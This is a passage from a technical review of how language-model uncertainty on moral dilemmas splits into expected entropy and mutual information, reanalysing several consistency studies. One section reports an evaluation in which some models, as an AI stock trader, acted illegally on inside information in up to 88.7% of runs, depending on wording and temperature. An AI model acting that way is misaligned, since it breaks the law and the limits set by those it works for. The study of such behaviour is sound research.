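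Random errors that pushed every verdict distribution towards 50/50 would raise conditional entropy, but it didn't rise. Dropout can also change a model's verdict from one pass to the next while leaving the model confident on each pass. Suppose that half of all masks (the sets of attention weights removed on a pass) lead a model to answer "Case 1" with a probability of 0.99, and the other half lead it to answer "Case 2" with the same probability, whatever the dilemma. If each scenario is run once with its own random mask, total entropy is one bit, conditional entropy is 0.08 bits and the apparent mutual information across scenarios is 0.92 bits. These are the same numbers as for the model that favors the larger group, even though this model's answers don't depend on the dilemma.

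With dropout on and one fresh mask per scenario, the formula therefore no longer isolates the effect of the scenario. It estimates how much the answer depends on scenario and mask together, which the chain rule divides into

I(answer; scenario, mask) = I(answer; scenario) + I(answer; mask | scenario).

The last term is the ensemble quantity, with dropout masks as the members. Without dropout, this term is zero, so the published value is only mutual information across scenarios. With dropout, some of the reported increase could come from real disagreement between members. Kwon and colleagues don't report running a scenario with several masks, so we can't tell how much from their results.

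### A reanalysis that would measure disagreement

The missing measurement requires no new scenarios or human data. Someone could run each scenario through the same model with, say, 20 different masks. Let pₓₖ be the verdict distribution for scenario x under mask k, pₓ its average over masks, and q the average of pₓ over scenarios. Then

- disagreement between masks = average over x of [H(pₓ) − average over k of H(pₓₖ)]
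- mutual information across scenarios = H(q) − average over x of H(pₓ).

A single mask per scenario estimates the sum of the two terms. In the example where the mask alone determines the answer, all 0.92 bits would be disagreement between masks. If a model favored the larger group under every mask, all of it would be in the scenario term. With 20 masks, the estimate of disagreement would be about 5% too low, and the small-ensemble correction described earlier would remove most of that error.

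Each dilemma should also appear with its two cases in both orders, and the results should record which group was spared as well as the case number. This would show directly whether dropout reduces position bias. A pilot with 100 scenarios from each dimension, two orders and 20 masks would take 36,000 passes per model at each dropout rate. Each pass produces only one token, so the smaller models would need only modest computation. Good models to start with would be Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, whose alignment scores improved most, and Qwen2.5-14B, whose score got worse.

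If the disagreement term stayed near zero while the scenario term rose, dropout would have made the models' answers depend more on the dilemma. If the disagreement term accounted for most of the rise, different dropout masks would be producing different verdicts. Only the second result would concern uncertainty across ensemble members, and it would still be subject to the earlier doubts about treating dropout as posterior sampling.

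Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend that future comparisons of alignment include a separate calibration control, chosen without using the human targets. For dropout, a researcher could raise the sampling temperature until a model's preference weights are, on average, as small as they are with dropout, then compare how far each set of weights is from the human weights. If the distances were equal, less extreme choices would be enough to explain the improvement. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a model ought to match the human weights at all.

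Repeated masks would also give a disagreement value for each dilemma, which an average over scenarios can't provide. One could then check whether the masks disagree more about swerving, where people's preference is weak, than about saving the larger group, where it is strong.

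## What does the split show across prompts and models on moral questions?

The dropout experiment by Kwon and colleagues compared a model's answers to different dilemmas. An older study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), compared answers to the same dilemma in different wordings and computed both terms of the split for 28 models, though under other names. No later study of moral verdicts appears to have reported both terms. Several have measured quantities that allow a rough reconstruction of the split, such as how often a model repeats its verdict or how often two models agree.

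### The split under other names

The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. "Should I tell a white lie?", which is very similar to the nurse's case, counts as high-ambiguity. Scherrer and colleagues gave each model every scenario in six forms, using three question templates and both orders of the two actions. At a temperature of one, they sampled each form five times for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten times for high-ambiguity ones. The six forms are an equally weighted prompt ensemble, and the study's measures match the terms of the split exactly.

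| Measure in the study | What it computes | Term of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal action entropy | Entropy of the verdicts averaged over the six forms | Total entropy |
| QF-E | Average of the six forms' own entropies | Expected entropy |
| 1 − QF-C | Average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each form to the average | Mutual information across members |

QF-C stands for question-form consistency. One chart in the paper plots 1 − QF-C against QF-E, so it shows the two terms directly.

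Most models had low total entropy when one action was clearly better and high total entropy when neither was, but their mutual information was about the same in both cases. Since the two terms add up to the total, expected entropy must account for most of the increase. This fits the conventional reading that ambiguous questions contain more uncertainty that no model could remove. It is probably the best evidence that the split can work on moral questions as its labels suggest.

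Six small models are exceptions, with high total entropy even on low-ambiguity scenarios. The split separates them into two groups that total entropy alone could not distinguish. Three models, all from OpenAI, had low entropy within each question form but gave contradictory verdicts across forms. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and found that the verdict changed with the order of the options and with the template. The other three, a Flan-T5 model from Google and two BLOOMZ models from BigScience, had high entropy within every form but were fairly consistent across forms.

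The Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ results also show that the word "aleatoric" can mislead. Annotators had judged one action in these scenarios clearly better, so the models' high expected entropy must come mostly from their own weakness rather than from ambiguity in the scenarios.

The study uses a lenient threshold for inconsistency, counting a model as inconsistent only if its mutual information exceeds 0.4 bits. A model that is always certain, but whose verdict depends on the order of the options in 40% of scenarios, would score exactly 0.4 bits. The study also assigns a 50/50 split to any form for which a model gives no valid answer. If a model always gives the same verdict on five forms and always refuses on the sixth, its expected entropy is 0.167 bits and its mutual information is 0.247 bits, although every valid verdict agrees. The small number of runs has a smaller effect. A model that answered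 at random would show about 0.14 bits of false disagreement with five runs per form and 0.06 bits with ten.

Seven models had clear preferences even in high-ambiguity scenarios, with an average total entropy of 0.7 bits, about the same as an 80/20 split. Four of them (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) tended to prefer the same actions. Any two of the four had a correlation of at least 0.75, but none correlated above 0.28 with any model in a cluster of mostly open-source models. An ensemble of these four would probably show little mutual information, even though the researchers chose the questions because they had no clear answer. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the four models similar leanings. If so, their agreement has a common source, as models' shared errors on factual questions do.

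Later studies used parts of this method. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) applies marginal action entropy to newer models and finds them generally consistent, but it uses repeated runs of one prompt, which gives only a single ensemble member's entropy. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses a measure closely related to mutual information, on a scale where a complete reversal between two answers scores about 0.46 instead of one bit. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) covers ten paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, but it measures the spread in meaning with a single score, which doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance.

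### Everyday dilemmas in different wordings

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested a much larger set of rewordings in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions, and four other models judged every version by choosing among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

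The researchers altered the dilemmas in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". In a smaller test, the researchers left the dilemma alone and changed the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to the system prompt.

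They also ran 200 of the original dilemmas 15 times on each model and reported the entropy of the verdicts as a fraction of its maximum, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Multiplying by 2.32 gives each model's entropy in bits. The other columns show how often three runs did not all give the same verdict and how often each change flipped the verdict.

| Model | Entropy (bits, reconstructed) | Three runs not identical | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System prompt |
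|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.22 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 0.20 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

If we treat the four models as an ensemble, their expected entropy on the original dilemmas is about 0.20 bits. Mutual information is harder to calculate because the study reports only how often pairs of models agreed. In the simplest case, two models each give the same verdict every time they see a given dilemma, but they disagree with each other on 30% of dilemmas. Their expected entropy is zero. Their mutual information is one bit on each dilemma where they disagree and zero on the rest, so it averages 0.3 bits.

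Pairwise agreement among the four models ranged from 63.4% to 77.3% and averaged 70.8%. If each model always repeats its verdict on a given dilemma, the average disagreement of 29.2% implies between 0.44 and 0.58 bits of mutual information. The exact value depends on how often the models split three to one, split two to two, or spread over more verdicts.

That reconstruction is too high if the agreement figures compare single runs, because some of the disagreement would then be due to chance. The three-run results suggest that two runs of the same model differ on about 5.5% of dilemmas. Subtracting this leaves 23.7% disagreement between models, and reducing the mutual information in proportion gives very roughly 0.36 to 0.47 bits. On either estimate, mutual information across the models is about two to three times their expected entropy. On the conventional reading, most of the uncertainty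 about these everyday conflicts would be epistemic.

The sampling temperature weakens that conclusion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, which makes each model look more certain than it would at a temperature of one. For example, a model that gives one of two single-token verdicts 70% of the time at a temperature of one would give it 89% of the time at 0.4, and its entropy would fall from 0.88 to 0.49 bits. At a temperature of one, the same four models would probably have more expected entropy, and their disagreement would be a smaller share of the total entropy.

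### When a change of wording flips the verdict

Flip rates can also be converted into mutual information by treating the original and altered dilemmas as a two-member prompt ensemble. If a model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, a flip rate of 24.3% means an average mutual information of 0.243 bits. Real models' verdicts vary even on the same prompt, so part of each flip rate is due to chance.

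Surface edits probably have a small real effect on verdicts, at least for GPT-4.1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits have little effect beyond noise, since the flip rate of 7.5% is within the 4% to 13% range for inconsistency across three runs. But this comparison overstates the noise. The study counts a flip when a single new run differs from the usual verdict, and three runs have more chances to differ from one another. With two plausible verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the three-run figure, or about 3% to 6% on average. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% is well above even its unadjusted three-run figure of 3.9%.

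The effect of point of view is much larger but harder to interpret. The retold stories drop the forum's slang. The models also received evaluation prompts fitted to each format, so some of the flips may come from the new question or its verdict labels. The researchers also acknowledge that changing the perspective can alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people are, and both can matter morally.

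Unlike paraphrases, persuasion edits can add evidence about the narrator. A careful judge might change the verdict after reading "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," so such a line works partly like the clarifications described earlier. It's harder to justify the effect of a narrator's self-defense, which increased blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points on average.

One dilemma shows how an ensemble of models can miss sensitivity to wording. A man makes tea for his girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, and questions her choice of Earl Grey. Three of the four models found no one at fault, while the fourth blamed the other party. When the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, all three blamed the man. If each model is certain of its verdict and the fourth kept its own, mutual information across models is 0.811 bits both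 before and after the edit, even though the majority verdict changed.

The models' uncertainty on repeated runs predicted which dilemmas would get a different verdict after an edit, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that often changes its verdict on a rerun will also appear to change it after an edit that has no effect. There may also be a real connection, since a small edit can more easily change the verdict of a model that is nearly undecided. In either case, expected entropy and sensitivity to wording are not independent signs of different problems.

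### Ten ethical instructions

Changing the moral standard has a larger effect than changing a trivial detail. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some deliberately absurd, under ten instructions. Nine of the instructions named an ethical outlook for the model to follow, and the tenth named none. The share of answers that favored pulling the lever varied widely.

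| Instruction | Lever pulled | Instruction | Lever pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | Deontology | 63% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | Egoism | 61% |
| Altruism | 76% | Safety first | 44% |
| Fairness | 67% | Lawfulness | 37% |
| None | 66% | Family loyalty | 31% |

The study has one answer for each combination of model, dilemma and instruction, so it can't show how much the answer would vary on a rerun. The rates still put limits on the mutual information. For example, the rates under utilitarianism and family loyalty differ by 51 points, so at least 51% of the answers must have changed between those two instructions. If every model always repeats its answer, the ten rates together imply an average of between 0.41 and 0.97 bits of mutual information across instructions. Without that assumption, which repeating the questions would test, the lower limit falls to 0.09 bits.

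A table of verdicts in the paper allows a similar reconstruction across models. Its 15 columns include separate entries for some models' reasoning and non-reasoning versions. All 15 verdicts agree on 11 of the 27 dilemmas. If the models always repeat their verdicts, the average mutual information across the columns is 0.44 bits. The paper doesn't say which instruction the table covers, but its overall rate of 63% is close to the 66% without an ethical instruction.

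Much of this disagreement comes from the models following different instructions, not from ignorance. When choosing between saving a best friend and saving five strangers, the models saved the friend 81% of the time under the family loyalty instruction and 13% under the fairness instruction. Some of the disagreement could still come from phrasing, because Ding and colleagues used only one wording for each outlook.

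*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) separates the effect of wording from that of ethical outlook by using three wordings for each of three schools of ethics. If the three utilitarian wordings produce different verdicts, for example, the disagreement can't come from a difference between schools. With four scenarios and three model families, the study has 108 combinations, each evaluated once. Without repeated runs, it can't separate either effect from chance.

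### One decision in many wordings

The strength of *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) is its repeated runs. They took a published scenario in which an AI stock trader can act illegally on inside information and reworded it in nine ways, from changing a single name to rewriting everything. They ran each version 300 times on seven models.

Llama 3.3 never broke the law under some company names but did so in 88.7% of runs under another version. If these two extreme versions form an ensemble, mutual information is 0.74 bits and expected entropy is 0.25 bits. Picking the extremes exaggerates the usual effect, of course. The study also reports Cramér's V, a measure of association whose square, for a yes/no outcome, is the share of the variance that lies between versions. Averages of V over the four models that sometimes broke the law imply the following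 approximate shares:

- 1% to 3% for changing the stock, the tool names, or the names of the AI system or its manager
- 4% to 6% for changing the company name or the formatting
- more than 28% for changing the wording and sentence structure

The remaining variance in each case is between runs of the same version. This is the earlier split expressed in terms of variance, with the share between versions in place of mutual information. Even completely changing the wording may therefore have left most of the variation within each version.

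The other three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the law in 27,000 trials, so both terms of their split are zero. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may reject insider trading however someone describes it, or that training may have taught them to recognize and refuse this published scenario. The split can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same verdict every time.

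The researchers then wrote three new scenarios, each with two defensible options, and tested nine models with five paraphrases at five levels of stakes. Newer models from two of the same developers varied widely. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing a given action differed by 99 percentage points between paraphrases, and the largest difference for GPT-5.4 was 97 points. This makes it less likely that recent models simply have stable moral policies. But it doesn't show why the earlier three never varied, because a model could consistently reject a crime and still vary between two defensible actions.

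These results also allow a reconstruction of the variance split. The study reports stability S, which falls as the paraphrases diverge, and decisiveness D, which falls as the average verdict approaches 50/50. From their definitions, the share of the variance that lies between the five paraphrases is

0.96 (1 − S)² / (1 − D).

In one scenario, an assistant at a financial company must decide whether to tell a customer details of the company's data policy or only link to it. Llama 3.3 had S = 0.59 and D = 0.15, so paraphrases accounted for about 19% of the variance and repeated runs for the rest. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Gemini 2.5 Pro had S = 0.76 and D = 0.83. Its verdicts varied much less overall, but paraphrases accounted for about 33% of the variance. A low stability score can therefore come mostly from variation between repeated runs rather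 than from wording.

### Weighting models by how well they agree

The reconstructions so far weight every model equally. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, instead learn a weight for each model. They asked several models to score the moral acceptability of 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum on a scale from 0 to 1, under each of five moral theories.

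The method assumes that every combination of dilemma and theory has a hidden label, acceptable or not. Starting from a rough guess, it estimates how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable cases, uses those estimates to update the probability of each label, and repeats until the estimates settle. A model has more influence if its scores separate the two labels well. No human supplies the labels, so a model counts as reliable when its scores fit the pattern that the models jointly produce.

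Combining the models' scores can turn weak preferences into a confident consensus. In the test with four models, the typical scores for acceptable cases were 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.66 for GPT-4o mini, 0.55 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, an average of 0.58. If all four give their typical scores to one case and the labels are equally likely beforehand, the consensus probability is about 99% under the reported parameters. The calculation multiplies the evidence from each model as if their errors were independent once the label is known. If two of the models had learned the same leaning from similar data, it would count that leaning twice.

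The scores also show how much the split depends on what the researcher asks for. If we treat each score as the probability of "acceptable" and assume that the models' scores are independent once the label is known, the reported averages and spreads for acceptable cases imply roughly 0.9 bits of expected entropy and only 0.05 bits of mutual information. Almost all of the uncertainty then appears aleatoric, whereas it appeared mostly epistemic when models chose verdicts in the other study of Reddit dilemmas. But the split is meaningful only if the scores are probabilities of verdicts, and a score of 0.58 may mean that an act is moderately acceptable rather than that the model is 58% sure it's acceptable.

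To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added an artificial model that gave each case a random score of 0 or 1. With a plain average, the random model's scores matched the result more closely than any real model's did, because its extreme scores outweighed the others' moderate ones. The learned weights gave it little influence, which is an advantage over equal weights. However, the method cannot detect a mistake that most of the models share.

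Four Llama models on their own produced only a weak consensus. The researchers tried to bring the least aligned model closer to the consensus by adjusting how it represents the names of two moral theories, but its agreement fell slightly on both. In the mixed pool, the same technique had raised Llama 2 13B's agreement score on deontology from 38 to 59 out of 100. Belonging to the same family evidently didn't make the Llama models' moral scores alike, although the models also differed in size and generation.

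### Which source of variation is largest?

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the largest change came from removing the structured question. When the models saw only the story and could respond freely, 55% of the verdicts differed from the structured ones. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the responses gave no verdict. But another model converted the free-form advice into verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. Some of the 55% must therefore be classification error, although the drop in blame is too large to be explained by such error alone.

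Among the structured conditions, changing the model produced the most disagreement between pairs, at 29.2%. Changing the point of view came next at 24.3%, followed by the two changes to the instructions at about 23%, persuasion at 10.8% and surface edits at 7.5%. The researchers instead conclude that the way of asking matters most, because they include the free-form condition and compare it mainly with edits to the story.

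The samples behind these figures also differ. The tests of instructions used 100 original dilemmas, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split evenly among four categories. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of dilemmas that flip easily, which raises the apparent effect of the instructions. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because the reported flip rates are inconsistent. For edits to the story, the rates for each verdict imply an overall rate of at least 18%, but the reported overall rate is 12.4%. Models would probably disagree more on this sample too, so the choice of model likely had a larger effect than either change to the structured instructions.

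The trolley problems give a less certain ranking. Two randomly chosen columns in the table by Ding and colleagues differ on 22% of dilemmas, while two randomly chosen ethical instructions change at least 21% of a model's answers. The figure for instructions is probably higher, since 21% assumes that their effects overlap as much as the rates allow. An unknown part of both figures is due to chance.

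Answers can vary more between repeated runs than between prompts or models, as Llama 3.3's answers about the data policy show. The largest difference between models in that scenario was between Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed the details almost every time, and Kimi K2.6, which did so in only 10% to 15% of runs. As a two-member ensemble, they have about 0.72 bits of mutual information and 0.27 bits of expected entropy. So even within one scenario, the main source of variation depends on which models are in the ensemble.

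Differences in temperature make the studies even harder to compare. The temperature was 1 for Scherrer and colleagues, 0.4 for the Reddit verdicts and 0.7 for the tests of reworded scenarios. Temperature can change the average verdict as well as the spread. In the insider-trading scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Only the 2023 survey and the study by Libert and colleagues ran every model several times on every wording, which is needed to separate the variation due to models, wordings and chance. The survey's models are now obsolete, and the newer study has only three scenarios of its own.

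## What do the terms mean when people disagree about the right verdict?

Repeated runs can show how much of the variation in moral verdicts comes from models, wordings and chance, but not whether any of it reflects ignorance, which depends on what the probabilities are meant to predict. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers read the same output in two ways. If a model gives "permissible" a probability of 55% for the nurse's lie, some would take this as the model's confidence that the verdict is right, and others as the share of people who would give that verdict. The model is a poor guide to this case on the first reading, but on the second it may be an excellent guide to how people's verdicts divide.

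Calibration can also be read both ways. For answers to which a model assigns 70% probability, it can mean that the answers are correct 70% of the time, or that people choose them 70% of the time.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts requires specifying the quantity to predict, the penalty for errors and the source of new data. It also shows that expected entropy is a principled estimate of the spread in a set of reference answers only if the model's purpose is to approximate those answers, and even then the estimate can be far off. An assistant trained to give good advice doesn't have that purpose.

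### One dilemma, three targets

The four-member ensemble from earlier gives "permissible" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Its total entropy is 0.993 bits, of which 0.699 bits is expected entropy and 0.294 bits is mutual information.

Suppose the target is *what a randomly chosen person would say*, and 80% of adults would call the nurse's lie permissible. Even someone who knows that figure has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about a random adult's answer, so human disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty for this target. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies this view to language models that stand in for a pool of human experts, treating the spread of the experts' answers as aleatoric and the model's uncertainty about that spread as epistemic.

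The ensemble's expected entropy of 0.699 bits is close to the true 0.722 only by coincidence. If 99% of adults agreed, the true value would be 0.081 bits, but the expected entropy would still be 0.699. Mutual information is an equally rough measure of the ensemble's error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true split to the ensemble's average is 0.198 bits if the public splits 80/20 and zero if it splits 55/45, but mutual information is 0.294 bits in both cases.

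This target also requires a named population. Suppose half of the adults have cared for a dying relative, and 95% of them call the lie permissible, compared with 65% of the others. Knowing which group a person belongs to reduces the average uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.610 bits. Baan and colleagues warn that a single human distribution can misrepresent the groups within it. So some of the "irreducible" uncertainty may exist only because we haven't specified precisely whose answer we want.

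Now suppose the target is *the correct verdict*, and the question gives all the relevant facts and has one right answer. A perfect judge would give that answer a probability of one, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and all 0.993 bits come from ignorance. Expected entropy still measures the doubt within each member and mutual information the disagreement between them, but both reflect ignorance of the same fact. If all four members gave 0.55, the mutual information would be zero, but the ensemble's average would be unchanged and just as far from the truth.

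The word "epistemic" is ambiguous here because it can mean that uncertainty comes from ignorance, but it usually also implies that more data would help. Uncertainty about the correct verdict could come entirely from ignorance even if no available data would reduce it. Survey answers would show what people say, but they would help identify the correct verdict only to the extent that people tend to be right, and nobody has a collection of moral questions labelled with the correct verdicts.

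A hospital can avoid this problem by creating a right answer. If it adopts a written rule that staff must never lie to patients, every label follows from the rule. Baan and colleagues observe that datasets that prescribe one answer in this way have no data uncertainty by definition. More labelled examples could then remove a model's ignorance, but only its ignorance of the hospital's rule.

The remaining target is *what a deployed system will answer*. Suppose a service sends each user to one of the four models at random and samples a verdict. Both terms then describe how much the service's answers vary. The provider could eliminate the mutual information by using only one model, and the expected entropy by always giving that model's more probable verdict. It could make both changes without learning anything about lying. The entropy that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured over repeated runs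 is most naturally read as a measure of this kind of variability.

### Realism, relativism and expressivism

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct verdicts. *Moral realists* believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, disagreement about the nurse's lie is like disagreement between doctors about a diagnosis. At least one side is mistaken, and both terms of the split measure ignorance. Borderline cases are an exception. A realist can accept that "permissible" is vague, as "tall" is, so that for some lies neither verdict is determinately right, and no model could remove that uncertainty.

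*Relativists* believe that a verdict is true or false only relative to a moral standard, such as that of a culture or a person. On this view, "Was the lie wrong?" leaves out something the answer depends on, just as "Who is the president of this country?" does. The missing standard belongs in the specification term of the three-term formula. In the two-term split, it can appear in either term. Suppose two models can both correctly apply a comfort-first standard and an honesty-first standard. If neither can identify which standard the user means, both may answer 50/50, which gives one bit of expected entropy. If each assumes a different standard, one answers "yes" with certainty and the other "no", which gives one bit of mutual information. Naming the standard would bring either figure to zero.

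*Expressivists* believe that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval of lying, instead of describing facts. In the simplest version of this view, there are no moral facts to be uncertain about. A person's 60/40 split would then be ambivalence, and a disagreement between two people would be a clash of attitudes. More developed versions, such as Simon Blackburn's, allow that I may be mistaken if my attitude would change as I became better informed and more sensitive. Something like epistemic uncertainty is then possible, as doubt about whether an attitude would survive that improvement. Applying any of this to a language model requires a further assumption, because it's unclear whether models have attitudes or only reproduce the way people express theirs.

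A model can also be evaluated without settling which verdict is right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that moral ground truth is unattainable outside extreme cases, because reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Averaging people's verdicts doesn't solve this, because different ways of combining them give different results and some combinations are inconsistent. Snoswell and colleagues propose asking whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them and whether it treats similar cases alike. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that evaluate language models' moral competence, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

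Entropy is a poor measure of reasonableness in this sense. If two models each give probability 1 to opposite verdicts on the nurse's lie, the mutual information is one bit, even though both verdicts may be reasonable. An ensemble that gives 1% probability to a monstrous verdict and 99% to a sensible one has a total entropy of only 0.08 bits.

### Credence in moral theories

An ensemble whose members disagree about a moral question can look like a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person has a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend that, if the theories' assessments are comparable, the person multiply each theory's assessment of an option by their credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

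For example, suppose the nurse has 60% credence in a theory on which the lie is 3 units better than the truth, and 40% credence in one on which it is 10 units worse. The expected value of lying, compared with telling the truth, is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 units.

She should tell the truth, even though she thinks the lie is probably the better act. An ensemble that averages 60/40 has a total entropy of 0.971 bits whether the possible wrong is trivial or grave, so its entropy can't replace this calculation. The example also shows why moral uncertainty is awkward for expressivists, as the book discusses. How sure someone is that an act is wrong differs from how wrong they think it is, and a single attitude of disapproval that varies only in strength doesn't obviously capture both.

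An ensemble member is not a moral theory, because its verdicts may rest on consequences in one case and on duties in another, and nothing forces them to follow from any consistent set of principles. Members can also disagree about ordinary facts. Two models whose verdicts both rest on consequences will give different verdicts if only one predicts that the dying man will discover the lie. Conversely, someone completely uncertain whether to accept a theory based on consequences or one based on care for others will still be certain that the lie is permissible if both theories permit it.

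The members' frequencies aren't credences either. A credence should change with the arguments for and against a theory, whereas the share of models that answer "permissible" changes when a developer releases two more models of the same family. The researcher chooses how many instructions in a prompt ensemble mention duty, so three out of ten doesn't amount to a 30% credence in deontology, the family of theories based on duties.

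A researcher can deliberately assign a moral theory to each ensemble member. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) have a language model score actions from five ethical perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, social justice and care ethics. They combine the scores into probabilities with a method that uses a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, and train another system on the result. Disagreement between members is then disagreement between the model's versions of the five theories. Anyone who treats the combined score as a judgment under moral uncertainty would still have to defend the weight each theory receives.

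A distribution over theories need not consist of credences either. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each case with three numbers that sum to one, its degrees of membership in consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. A 0.5 for consequentialism means that the case involves a good deal of reasoning about outcomes, not that consequentialism has a 50% chance of being true. High entropy means that a case mixes several kinds of moral consideration, but the right verdict may still be obvious.

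### Flagging questions without interpreting them

Someone could accept all of this and keep using the split. Suppose a hospital's assistant refers a question to the ethics committee whenever its models disagree. The hospital only needs the referred questions to be worth the committee's time, and it can check that by looking at what the committee does with them. It doesn't need to know whether the disagreement is epistemic, or whether there are moral facts.

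This is a good defense of measuring disagreement, and it doesn't depend on any of the readings above. But which questions the hospital should flag depends on why it wants a person involved. If it wants labels to improve its forecasts of human opinion, it should flag questions where the models lack information about that opinion. If it doesn't want a machine to decide contested matters, it should also flag questions where the models correctly predict an even split. When all four members forecast 50/50, the mutual information is zero, so a flag based on mutual information would leave the question to the machine.

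*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* makes the same distinction when choosing which answers experts should label. On ChaosNLI, a set of language questions that each have many human labels, ranking by the epistemic component made better use of a labelling budget than ranking by total uncertainty. But it did no better than a simple rule based on counts, so the extra modelling may not be worth the effort.

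Evidence from factual questions doesn't transfer easily to contested moral ones, because disagreement between models helps most when one answer is correct. Any flag based on entropy will also miss a question that divides people if every model confidently gives the same verdict. How often that happens has to be measured.

### Indecision or a forecast?

Before comparing a model's spread with human disagreement, we need to know what the spread within one ensemble member represents. If a member gives 60% to "permissible", that could reflect uncertainty about whether the lie was permissible, or it could reproduce the share of people who give that answer, with no uncertainty about the verdict. A person can easily separate the two by saying, "I'm sure the lie was fine, but I expect four in ten people would disagree."

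A researcher can separate them in a model by asking two questions in separate conversations. In one, the model gives its verdict on the lie, with "permissible", "wrong" and "I can't decide" as options. In the other, it forecasts how many of 100 adults in a named country would call the lie permissible. The researcher then compares both results with a survey from that country. For the verdicts, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) offers a suitable measure. It runs a model as many times as there are human judgments of a dilemma, then takes the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. The same subtraction works for the forecast.

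Suppose 58% of adults say an act is "permissible". One model gives that verdict in 98% of runs but forecasts that 60 out of 100 adults would give it. Its verdict rate differs from the public's by 40 percentage points and its forecast by 2, so the model can predict the disagreement even though its verdict distribution doesn't show it. Another model says "permissible" in 60% of runs but forecasts 95 out of 100. Its verdicts match the public's closely only by accident, since its forecast is 37 points too high.

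Two changes to the prompts would test the interpretation further. The first is to name a different country, which should change the forecast. If the verdict also changes, the model may be treating the verdict question as a question about local opinion. The second is to add the option "I can't decide", which should draw probability away from both verdicts if the answers are split because of indecision. The dilemmas should be new, because a model may have learned the results of published surveys.

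With several models, the researcher can split the uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information separately for each question. Mutual information between forecasts comes close to measuring epistemic uncertainty, because a survey can show which forecasts were wrong, but there is no comparable check for verdicts.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) ran the indecision part of this test. People and language models had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In one version they could also choose to flip a coin. People chose the coin flip across most of the scenarios, and the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve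 the kidney" or "I need more information". The models still rarely chose these, although the wording made some difference for two of them.

### Does the spread follow human disagreement?

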